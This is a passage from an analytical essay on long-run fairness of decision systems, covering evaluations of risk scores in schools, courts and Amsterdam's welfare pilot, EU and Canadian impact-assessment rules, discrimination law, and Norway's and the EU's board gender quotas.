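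This assumes that first loans affect later creditworthiness only through the payment record, and that a good record still predicts creditworthiness as well as it did in the old data. A year of small payments may be easier to keep up than the obligations in that data, so a good record may now predict less. To assess fairness, the bank also has to check how a good record relates to later creditworthiness in each group. If a good record adds only 15 points in the eastern districts, the gain there is 3 points, not 6. The bank should keep following people for the full ten years, even if it acts on the early forecast.

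Spillovers can bias a trial as well as a forecast. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) describes this problem in New York City's system for matching pupils to high schools. If advice leads one group of pupils to apply to a particular programme, pupils who didn't get the advice have less chance of getting in, so the advice looks more effective than it was. The researchers could estimate such effects by simulating the match, because admissions follow known rules. Labour markets don't follow such rules, so an evaluator can instead treat some whole towns and not others, but this leaves fewer independent comparisons, and commuting can still carry effects between towns.

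Many institutions also update their models during a study. The evaluation then measures the effect of using a regularly updated model, which is worth studying but doesn't show whether the latest version works. It helps to record which version scored each person and to keep a random share of cases on the old version. However, that share may soon be too small to measure a gap between groups, and keeping people on the old version may be hard to justify once it has a known fault.

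Finally, the institution may not record race or another sensitive attribute. Gohar and colleagues note that privacy laws often limit access to such data and that research on long-term fairness has hardly addressed the problem. Guessing the attribute from names or addresses makes gaps look smaller. With two equally large groups and guesses that are right 80% of the time, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. An evaluator can correct for this if the errors are unrelated to outcomes, but the errors may be related to them. For example, guesses based on addresses tend to misclassify minority families in rich districts. Asking people is better, though those who distrust the institution may not answer.

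### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Few evaluations of real systems have followed people for long. One of the largest is *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). From 2012, Wisconsin predicted how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 was to graduate from high school on time, and labelled each one as low, moderate or high risk. Schools could see the labels online and decide for themselves how to respond.

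The predictions were informative. Among about 215,000 pupils, nearly 97% of those at low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. This does not show that the labels helped anyone, so Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs. A pupil with a score of 0.75 usually received a high-risk label and one with 0.76 a moderate-risk label, although their prospects were almost the same.

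| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be a considerable success, but the labels may have had no effect. Despite the huge dataset, the estimate uses fewer than 2,000 pupils, so the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 10 points or more. Reliably detecting a 4.8-point effect would take roughly four times as many pupils near the cut-off. The comparison also does not measure any effect on pupils with much lower scores, or any benefit that schools got from having the system at all.

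It also cannot identify what helped, if anything did. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, the state never systematically recorded what schools did in response to the labels. The state also trained new models every year. It trained the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016, because later pupils had not yet reached graduation.

The system may have disadvantaged non-White pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues could not establish whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

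They also argue that the state could have chosen pupils just as well by looking at schools and districts instead of individuals, since five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. This assumes that help works equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. If it works best for certain pupils within a school, information about individual pupils could still be valuable.

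Most randomised trials of similar systems have been too short to measure long-run effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. Using a surrogate index would require assuming that fewer absences lead to more graduations.

### Risk scores in American courts

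Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) evaluated the scores in two ways, with very different results.

Nonviolent offenders who just made the cut-off for a recommended alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders not covered by the scores to account for other trends. They found no net effect on imprisonment and no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. Judges had become more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards those with high ones. Someone who studied only the cut-off could easily have mistaken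 this shift for an overall fall in imprisonment.

The effects on fairness depended on how judges used the scores. Young defendants have high scores because age predicts reoffending well. Their chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation, but they often treated youth as a reason for leniency. Racial disparities showed no clear change statewide, though the data couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentences for black defendants. Racial disparities increased in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there were harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Simulations in the version Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024 suggest that imprisonment would have fallen if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, but young defendants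 would have received longer sentences.

Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. An evaluation of the first year alone would therefore have overstated their lasting influence.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges in randomly chosen cases saw a score and a recommendation on whether to demand cash bail. In interim data on 1,891 cases, judges agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when they hadn't seen it and 76% when they had. Their error rate didn't change. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse, mostly because courts would have demanded bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

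This design avoids selective labels only if the score affects defendants through the judge's decision and in no other way. A judge who told a defendant about the score would undermine the method. Judges may also carry over habits from cases with scores to cases without them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County trial to study how such features of an experiment can alter its results.

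*Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial in Utah that assigned defendants instead of cases. If a judge saw the score at a defendant's first arrest, judges also saw it at every later one. This design suits long-run questions better because each defendant stays under one policy, but judges can still learn from the scores they see.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which used five years of real decisions to audit a public employment system, independent evaluations of AI systems in public services are still rare. Amsterdam allowed an independent evaluation of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrongful selection is a real burden.

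The city decided that this burden should fall equally on different groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the metric the city chose, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. An agency can calculate this by checking only the people it flags, whereas the more familiar false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound.

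Amsterdam first tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. The city then reweighted the applicants in the training data, and most of the model's bias by nationality disappeared in the tests.

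From June to August 2023 the model screened all new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find errors than those caseworkers had ordered. The city abandoned the project that November.

The test data came from an earlier period, and caseworkers had found over half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas they normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model's threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. The applicants may have changed. The investigators' judgement may also have changed, because the city admitted that its label was open to interpretation. Nobody can tell, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers,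 leaving nothing to compare it with.

Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have provided that comparison and exposed fewer people to an unproven model. It would not have satisfied the city's council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which had asked the city to stop the experiment in March 2022, arguing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A better trial could have shown whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers, but it would not have settled whether the city was entitled to test the model on people who had no choice but to apply.

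## Putting the model into an impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written account of whom a decision system will affect, how it could harm them and how the institution will respond. Institutions usually complete it before they start using the system, so it is a natural place to record a dynamic fairness model. However, the official versions leave out most of the information needed for such a model.

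### What official assessments cover

The EU's AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, deployers (organisations that use a system) must do one if they are public bodies or private providers of public services, or if they use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants usually doesn't have to do one. Nor does a lender that scores companies, because the credit category covers only natural persons.

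Before first use, the deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, whom this is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to those people. It must also describe human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the supervising authority.

The stated period of use does not determine how far ahead a bank must forecast effects. The bank can write that it will use a score for three years without considering how the people it refuses will be living in year ten. The assessment must cover harms to groups, but it need not set a goal for those groups or compare the outcome with what would happen without the system. The bank must update the assessment if it considers that any of the required elements has changed, but it does not have to check by a fixed date. *Towards a meaningful implementation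 of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, also criticises the limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The assessment is broader than a fairness model in one respect, since it concerns all fundamental rights. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 that the Act identifies.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the part of the Act that contains it. Article 27 concerns only the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, so it now applies from 2 December 2027. The other new date, 2 August 2028, is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

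A system already in service when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that adopts a score in November 2027 and never changes its design might never have to write an assessment. It is unclear whether yearly retraining on new data would count as a significant change.

After a system's release, Article 72 of the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*) requires providers, who develop a system or have it developed, to collect data on its performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's technical requirements. A bank that builds its own score is both provider and deployer. The Omnibus postponed the technical requirements and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 72 itself, so the monitoring duty requires little in practice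 before December 2027. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

This monitoring tracks the system rather than the people it affects. If the bank replaces its score after three years, monitoring of the old score ends, even though a default it led to may still be on someone's record. The technical requirements do address feedback in systems that keep learning, whose developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. That would cover something like the policing loop, but not a borrower's loss of her savings.

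Canada's federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment gives more attention to time. Under the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments complete a questionnaire before a system goes into production and publish the result. Their answers place the system on one of four levels, from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more human involvement in decisions. But each department rates the duration of its own system's effects in broad categories, and can answer that they will last for years without forecasting which groups will be better off by then.

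The City of Amsterdam's guide for its own developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), places the impact assessment in the first of five phases, when a team defines the problem and lists the groups the system may affect. The handbook acknowledges that ordinary evaluations do not account for change over time and treat refusing a creditworthy applicant as equally harmful to everyone. It also warns about feedback loops. One remedy it suggests for fraud detection is to add people whom investigators checked and cleared to the training data. This helps, but the data still omit everyone who was never investigated, so the problem of selective labels remains.

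Under the handbook's monitoring plan, staff investigate complaints and record the model's errors. This might have revealed the reversed bias in the city's welfare pilot, but it wouldn't show whether wrongly investigated applicants were poorer five years later.

| Scheme | Who does it | Effects by group | Horizon for effects | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scorers, some insurers | Risks of harm to each affected group | None, only a period of use | When the deployer considers that something has changed |
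| EU, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Only through the technical requirements | The system's lifetime | Continuous |
| Canada | Federal departments | Analysis by gender and other traits for higher-impact systems | A rating from brief to perpetual | On a schedule, and when the system's function or scope changes |
| Amsterdam's handbook | Teams that build AI for the city | Selection and error rates | None in the monitoring plan | Continuing record of complaints and errors |

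### Legal limits on treating groups differently

Several policies in the earlier models use different rules for different groups, such as separate cut-offs for loans. An assessment must determine whether this is legal. *Direct discrimination*, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as ethnicity. *Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

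In the EU, a lower cut-off for one ethnic group is direct discrimination against other applicants unless an exception for positive action applies. The Race Equality Directive allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for ethnic disadvantage, so a bank would need a basis in national law for such a cut-off. Courts have worked out the limits of positive action mostly in cases about jobs for women.

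The imaginary bank selects people by district, but that may not avoid the problem. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company, CHEZ, that had hung its meters at least six metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, but within reach elsewhere. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had chosen the district for reasons connected with ethnicity. It also held that a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma could complain. The bank should therefore record that it chose the eastern districts because it used to refuse everyone there.

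A more cautious bank could offer first loans in every district to people without a credit record. The gap would then narrow more slowly. If the bank made the same number of first loans, with the same assumed effect as before, but spread them over all applicants who aren't yet creditworthy, the gap in year ten would be about 15.5 points instead of 11.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination but makes an exception for special programmes that serve people who would otherwise lack credit. Adjusting results after seeing who benefits is risky, however. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion test because too few minority candidates had passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Hu, Lear and Zhang's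 reversals of close decisions could face a similar challenge.

The US federal government began to retreat from disparate-impact rules in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing them. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit regulation and restricting special programmes that use race or sex. In December, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. In January 2026, the housing department proposed withdrawing its own.

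None of these steps repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But an American lender now faces less federal pressure to avoid neutral rules that widen gaps between groups, and more legal risk if it uses group membership to close them. Its assessment should state when the lender last checked the law.

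### An entry for a lender

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a template under Article 27. The entry below adds what a dynamic fairness model needs, using the imaginary bank's forecasts for first loans with new staff.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | People in the eastern districts have the same chance of becoming creditworthy as equally able and willing people elsewhere. We aim to halve the 20-point gap within ten years. |
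| Policy | Each year we offer small first loans to a quarter of the eastern applicants who are not yet creditworthy. |
| Metric | The gap in the share of applicants who are creditworthy. Beside it we publish each area's applicants, approvals, average savings and unpaid bills. |
| Assumed effects and sources | Each year, 10% of creditworthy people lose that status (our records). A first loan raises the yearly chance of gaining it from 0.067 to 0.2 (our guess). Burke and colleagues found no average effect on credit scores in a trial of a similar loan. |
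| Forecast per 100 eastern applicants | 47 creditworthy in year 5 and 49 in year 10. If a first loan raises the chance only to 0.12, 43 and 44. If it lowers the chance to 0.03, 38 and 37. Without the policy, 40. We assume 60 elsewhere. |
| Protections | At least 40 standard loans and at most 10 defaults a year per 100 eastern applicants. We refuse no sound applicant elsewhere to narrow the gap. |
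| Monitoring dates | Defaults every quarter, a review with residents every two years, and full evaluations after years 5 and 10. |
| Results that trigger a change | We pause first loans if defaults pass the limit. We redesign or end them if the average gap over years 3 to 5 is above 17 points, if it shrinks only because other districts decline, or if the loans cost more borrowers their homes or savings. |
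| Who answers for it | The head of small-business lending, by name, who can stop the loans and must explain the results to the board and the residents. |

The assumed effect of a first loan is the weakest part of this entry. Readers can see that the main forecast depends on this guess and that the closest evidence is discouraging.

The limit of 17 points replaces the test in the bank's goal statement, which counted the policy as a failure if the gap was no smaller after five years. That test was poor because, with only 100 applicants from each area in a year, chance alone would make the measured gap smaller about half the time even if the true gap were still 20 points. Combining three years gives 300 applicants from each area and a standard error of about 4 points. With a limit of 17, the bank has roughly a one-in-four chance of continuing a policy that does nothing, and about the same chance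 of ending or redesigning one that works as forecast. Moving the limit would lower one of these risks but raise the other, while a bank with more applicants could reduce both. The bank still needs a comparison group to learn whether the loans caused any change.

Much of the entry would fit into an Article 27 assessment. The forecast of defaults describes a risk of harm, and the triggers describe what the bank will do about it. The goal and the expected benefits would have to go in an appendix. If staff grant first loans without using AI, Article 27 doesn't cover those loans, even though they do more than any other part of the policy to change people's prospects.

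### The privacy cost of following people

To learn whether a refusal in year one still affects someone in year ten, the bank has to keep records on a person who never became its customer. It may also need to know their ethnicity, savings and unpaid bills. EU data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose, and it gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health.

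The Digital Omnibus lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. Deployers may not pass the data on to others and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

These safeguards make long studies difficult. A bank that corrects a bias in year two must then delete its ethnicity records, which it would need in year ten to see whether the gap had reopened. It can't give the records to an outside evaluator or pool them with those of other banks, though it can share anonymous totals. It is also doubtful whether ten years of research into people's finances counts as detecting bias. The bank might need another legal basis, such as explicit consent, and people who refused would be missing from the data,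 just like people the bank loses track of.

The bank can reduce the intrusion by using only the data required for each question. To calculate the share of eastern applicants who are creditworthy each year, it needs only that year's totals. It needs linked records to tell whether the same people made progress or poorer families moved away, but a sample may be enough. Rounding published counts to the nearest five would make individuals harder to identify, and with 100 applicants it would change a rate by at most 2 percentage points.

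Lending and debt collection staff should have no access to the research records, because they could use information about someone's unpaid bills to make lending decisions or pursue debts. The bank has no good reason to collect the data if no plausible finding would change the policy.

### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, challenges the idea that an algorithm can be fair at all. Whether an algorithm's statistics are fair has little bearing on what happens to people. Examining the algorithm also can't settle whether the whole system of decisions is fair, because the institution, its staff and the people it decides about all affect the result.

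One of his examples is the introduction of risk scores for bail in Kentucky, which helped white defendants more than black ones. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties increased releases more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which an audit of the score alone would have missed.

Narayanan also argues that the focus on disparities hides other wrongs. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, yet as far as he knows no seller has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. Candidates for low-paid jobs must still perform for a machine, which the people who build such tools rarely have to do. He asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap, since courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed.

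A gap in error rates can be evidence that a lending system treats people unfairly, even if the gap is not the unfairness itself. "Category error" is therefore too strong if it means that the statistics are irrelevant. Narayanan accepts that metrics can serve as diagnostics, and he credits public scrutiny of disparities with some changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a biased résumé screener.

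A dynamic fairness model answers part of Narayanan's argument because it evaluates a policy by what later happens to people. He wants researchers to study interventions instead of predictions, and to include spillovers and staff behaviour. But a poor dynamic model has the same problem he criticises. If it treats a credit score as well-being, or assumes that caseworkers follow recommendations, its forecasts may be as poor a guide to people's lives as an error rate is. The bank's problem then lies in its model of effects instead of its metric, though it can at least check that model against what happens.

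The model doesn't address other parts of Narayanan's argument. A forecast that the gap will close doesn't give a refused applicant an explanation or an appeal, and he considers the lack of such protections a main cause of harm. The forecast also can't determine how much inequality an institution must repair, which he thinks is a question for democratic politics. He argues that if the public rejects a criterion, it will meet fierce resistance even when the argument for it is brilliant. The imaginary bank consults only the residents of the districts it wants to help, who are just part of the public.

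Narayanan's most awkward point for dynamic fairness draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract. They discover how much they value one thing against another by choosing between actual policies, so they can't settle their goals first. Schwöbel and Remmers, by contrast, want decision-makers to state the goal independently of any formula, and a bank that writes down its signs of failure before seeing forecasts is guarding against choosing a model because its results are convenient.

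Both concerns are reasonable. The residents may not know how many defaults they would accept for a smaller gap until they see the figures for five policies. The bank can let them revise the goal then, provided it keeps the first version and records who changed the goal, when and why. Narayanan similarly suggests that institutions may have to work out their goals while building and evaluating a model.

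## A full example: quotas for women on company boards

Schwöbel and Remmers try out their method on the choice of company directors, a decision that people make rather than computers. They count it as algorithmic in a broad sense because the people who choose directors follow rules, even if unwritten ones. A quota adds a written rule that each sex must hold at least a certain share of the seats. Norway passed such a law in late 2003 and enforced it fully from 2008, so researchers have followed its effects for longer than those of most automated systems.

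### The goals

In *Positive action measures to ensure full equality in practice*, a report for the European Commission, Senden and Selanec (2012) give three goals for positive action measures. The first is to improve women's ability to compete for existing opportunities, a goal that Schwöbel and Remmers equate with Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. The second is to limit the damage that unequal family duties do to women's careers. The third is balanced representation of men and women in bodies with significant power, either because such bodies should resemble the people they govern or because mixed teams may make better decisions.

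A board quota directly changes only representation. It improves women's ability to compete only if the new directors change something for other women, and it does little about family duties. Schwöbel and Remmers report that flexible hours, part-time work and company childcare seem to be the least effective alternatives, and that flexible and part-time work can reinforce the traditional division of labour at home. Norway extended parental leave from 18 weeks in 1986 to more than a year by 2005, but this had no significant effect on mothers' chances of reaching the best-paid tenth of their company.

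### Parity that lasts without a quota

Demographic parity looks like the natural metric for balanced representation. Laws usually set a date some years ahead for reaching it, since few people want companies to replace their boards overnight. But a permanent quota can satisfy the metric whatever happens to women elsewhere. Let $n_t$ be the share of women that companies would choose for their boards in year $t$ if the law left them free, and let $k$ be the legal minimum. If companies do no more than they must, the actual share is

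$$W_t=\max(k,\,n_t)$$

With $k=40\%$, women hold 40% of seats whether companies would freely have chosen 39% or 5%.

Schwöbel and Remmers therefore want $n_t$ itself to reach parity, so that balanced boards become the equilibrium without a quota. This leads them back to women's ability to compete, because $n_t$ rises only if more women meet companies' criteria or companies change them. For example, a company that insists on experience as a chief executive will find few women as long as most chief executives are men. Schwöbel and Remmers also assume that men and women with equally free choices would choose similar careers, which they admit is controversial.

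People who value representation for its own sake need not accept this change of metric. If they think a company's power is legitimate only when both sexes share it, a permanent quota gives them what they want. Lasting parity is the better metric for people who see the shortage of women directors as a symptom of unequal chances.

### What happened in Norway

Supporters of quotas predicted that women directors would help other women rise and encourage younger ones to aim higher, which would raise $n_t$. Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, tested this prediction on four groups of women.

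| Who might benefit | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Women appointed to boards | Women directors before and after the law | The later ones were better qualified, and the pay gap within boards shrank |
| Other women in the same companies | Companies that had to add many women and companies that had to add few | No robust evidence of a benefit |
| Women as qualified as directors but without a seat | Their careers before and after the law | No clear effect |
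| Young women | Business graduates and science graduates | Early careers improved, but similarly in both fields; enrolment in business courses did not change |

The science graduates are a useful comparison because the quota should have affected them much less. Without them, the business graduates' progress would have looked like a success for the law. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that, seven years after the quota took full effect, it had made very little discernible difference to women in business outside the boardroom.

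The small number of seats partly explains this. Suppose a quota covers 400 companies with five directors each and raises women's share from 9%, roughly the Norwegian figure when the law passed, to 40%. Women gain 620 seats, in a country where more than a million women work. Any wider benefit would have to come almost entirely from changes in other people's behaviour, and seven years may be too short to see them, since a woman who started university in 2008 was only in her mid-twenties by the end of that period.

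Other research has found little more. Wang and Kelan studied Norwegian listed companies from 2001 to 2010. They found that slightly more women were appointed chief executive in the first years after the reform, but found no significant effect once the quota was fully in force. BI Norwegian Business School's *Meagre policy effects of gender quotas* (2020) describes a similar result in politics. Benny Geys and Rune Sørensen used 20 years of data on a quota for the executive boards of Norwegian municipalities, and found that more women joined the boards but the wider effects were disappointing.

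Norway began a second test in June 2023, when the government extended the 40% rule to private limited companies, which are more numerous than public ones and often have only a few owners. In *What Do Corporate Boards Do?*, Blandhol, Huitfeldt and Schreiner are comparing the newly covered companies with private companies that already met the quota and with public companies. About a sixth of the companies that had fallen short met the quota within a year. Owners and managers work more closely together in private companies, so women directors might have more influence on promotions there than they did in public companies.

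### The European deadline

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* (2022) gave listed companies in the EU, other than small and medium-sized ones, until 30 June 2026 to reach one of two targets. The sex with fewer seats, usually women, should hold either 40% of non-executive seats or 33% of all board seats. Non-executive directors supervise a company, while executive directors also run it day to day.

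A company that misses its target must choose directors by comparing candidates against criteria set in advance and explain the shortfall. It faces penalties for breaking these rules, but not for missing the target. According to the preamble, more women on boards will probably help to close the gender gaps in employment and pay. Bertrand and colleagues had published their contrary evidence from Norway three years earlier.

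The latest EU-wide figures come from *Gender balance in business and finance 2025* by the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency that tracks the largest listed companies in each country. In October 2025 women held 38.2% of non-executive seats, up from 34.8% three years earlier, and 33.6% of all seats. Nine member states had reached 40% of non-executive seats, but in five others women held less than a fifth. An average can be just below 40% even if every company meets the target, because the directive rounds to whole seats. A company with eight non-executive directors, for example, needs only three women, or 37.5%.

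Many governments were late. Melis's *Women at the top, two thirds of countries in compliance* reports that 18 of the 27 member states had rules in place shortly before the deadline. Poland's rules took effect only on 18 August 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. Poland Insight's *EU Directive Pushes for More Women on Corporate Boards* reports that only about one in ten of the more than 100 affected Polish companies met the requirements before the deadline. In Spain, by contrast, IESE Insight found that 28 of the 35 companies in the main share index had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

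Austria raised its quota for women on supervisory boards from 30% to 40% on the day of the deadline, when women's average share was 31.7% (Martinek, 2026, *Wie Frauen mehr Kontrolle übernehmen sollen*). Three months later, women held 174 of 524 supervisory seats, or 33.1%, but only 29 of 190 seats on the boards that manage the companies (trend, 2026, *Frauenanteil in Vorständen börsennotierter Firmen steigt*).

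Binding rules do seem to raise the number of women on boards. The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU's Gender Balance Directive* gives women's share of seats by type of national rule:

| National rule | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding quota | 10.6% | 39.6% |
| Softer measures | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| None | 13.2% | 17% |

Countries with binding quotas gained 29 points, about eight more than those with softer measures and 25 more than those with none. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the rules, since governments that adopt quotas may also face more public pressure for equality.

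The figures for executives are much less encouraging. In Italy, which has a binding quota, women hold 50.7% of non-executive seats in the largest companies but only 7.4% of executive ones. Across the EU, their share of executive seats has risen by 0.6 points a year since 2012, compared with 1.7 points for non-executive seats. At that pace, women would hold about 26% of executive seats when the directive expires at the end of 2038. According to the preamble, senior managers are the main source of new directors, so slow progress among executives makes it less likely that boards would stay balanced after the rule expires.

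### The objections

Critics argue that a quota harms the women it promotes. Colleagues may assume that a woman got her seat only because of the quota, and if companies appoint less qualified women, employers may come to think less of women in general. Coate and Loury's model shows how such a belief could sustain itself.

*Director informativeness following board gender balancing* (Eckbo and Ødegaard, 2025) looked for this effect in share prices. When a director buys shares in their own company, the price usually rises, because investors think the director knows something. According to NHH's *Stock market data undermine myths about female board members*, the study covered all reported purchases by insiders on the Oslo exchange from 1997 to 2016. Before the quota, investors did not react on average when women directors bought shares, but afterwards they reacted about as strongly as they did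 to purchases by men.

This is good evidence against stigma among investors, though it doesn't show whether other directors listen to the women on their boards. The finding that later women directors were better qualified than earlier ones also counts against the objection.

Another worry is that companies won't find enough qualified women. Schwöbel and Remmers reply that 46% of women aged 30 to 34 in the EU had a degree in 2019, compared with 35% of men. That reply is weak because boards look for people with decades of experience. Evidence from the boards themselves is more useful, but economists have disagreed about it. Ahern and Dittmar reported in 2012 that Norway's quota led to younger, less experienced boards and lowered companies' value.

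Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn later found no such loss. Boards had as many members who had run large companies as before, and directors didn't have to sit on more boards. Some companies changed to a legal form that the quota didn't cover, but those with the fewest women were no more likely than others to do so. Thorburn told Science Norway that companies did neither better nor worse in the long run. These results suggest that Norway had enough candidates for its public companies. They also undermine a main argument for the law, that women directors would raise profits.

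The objection that quotas are unfair to men is harder to answer with data. If a ten-member board has one woman and can't grow, three men must lose their seats to meet a 40% quota. In a 2010 European survey that Schwöbel and Remmers cite, 77% of people wanted more women in management, but only 19% favoured legal quotas.

The EU directive burdens individual men less than Norway's law does. A company that falls short of the target must prefer a woman only if she is as well qualified as the best man, and it can still choose him for a strong reason specific to him. These limits come from EU case law. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women, but in 1997 it accepted one that allowed exceptions.

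The effect of such a preference depends on how often candidates tie. Suppose a company would choose three women and seven men for ten seats without the preference, and equally qualified women applied for two of the seats that would go to men. The preference raises the number of women from three to five. If the company never recognises a tie, the number stays at three. The directive therefore lets a rejected woman see the company's comparison of the candidates. If she can show facts suggesting that she was equally qualified, the company must prove that it followed the rule.

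A man who loses a seat under Norway's stricter rule could ask what his loss achieves. Selanec (2014), who co-wrote the Commission report, treats the effectiveness of positive action as key to its legitimacy. The evidence so far shows little benefit to women outside the boardroom, so the best answer is that balanced representation matters now, or that he had an unfair advantage before. Bertrand and colleagues' finding about qualifications doesn't establish whether he had that advantage, because it compares the new women directors with earlier women directors and not with the men who left.

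### When to end the quota

Article 4(1) of the UN women's convention requires governments to end measures such as quotas "when the objectives of equality of opportunity and treatment have been achieved". The condition concerns opportunity and treatment, so a legally required 40% share of women on a board does not meet it. In 2004, the committee that monitors the convention added that governments should end the measures only after the results have lasted for some time, and should not simply set an end date in advance.

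The EU directive sets an end date of 31 December 2038, but the Commission must first judge whether progress is "sufficiently sustainable" and consider an extension. Such a review can extend a quota without testing whether companies still need it. Italy's 2011 quota was meant to last three board terms, but in 2019, before it expired, parliament extended it to six and raised the minimum to 40%.

Four kinds of data would help to decide whether a quota has become redundant:

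| Data | Sign that it can end | Sign that it is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of each board | Most boards are well above the minimum | Many boards are exactly at the minimum |
| New appointments where the quota no longer applies | Women keep getting about 40% or more | Their share falls |
| Women among executives and other likely candidates | Close to their share of board seats | Far below it, as in Italy |
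| Equally qualified candidates, with no preference for either sex | Men and women have equal chances | Men are still more likely to get the seat |

Women's share of new appointments gives an earlier warning of decline than their share of seats. *2026 State of Board Leadership* (2026), by the American campaign group 5050WOB, follows about 3,000 companies in the United States, which has no national quota. Women's share of new appointments fell from 41.0% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2024 and 29.1% in 2025, while their share of seats kept rising, from 28.0% to 30.1%, because most of the directors who left were men. In the year to June 2026, women received only 22.7% of appointments, and their share of seats fell for the first time in more than a decade.

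The report doesn't test what caused the fall. Companies had faced less legal pressure since 2022, when a court struck down California's board quota, but other things changed too. Even so, the fall shows that years of growth don't guarantee lasting parity.

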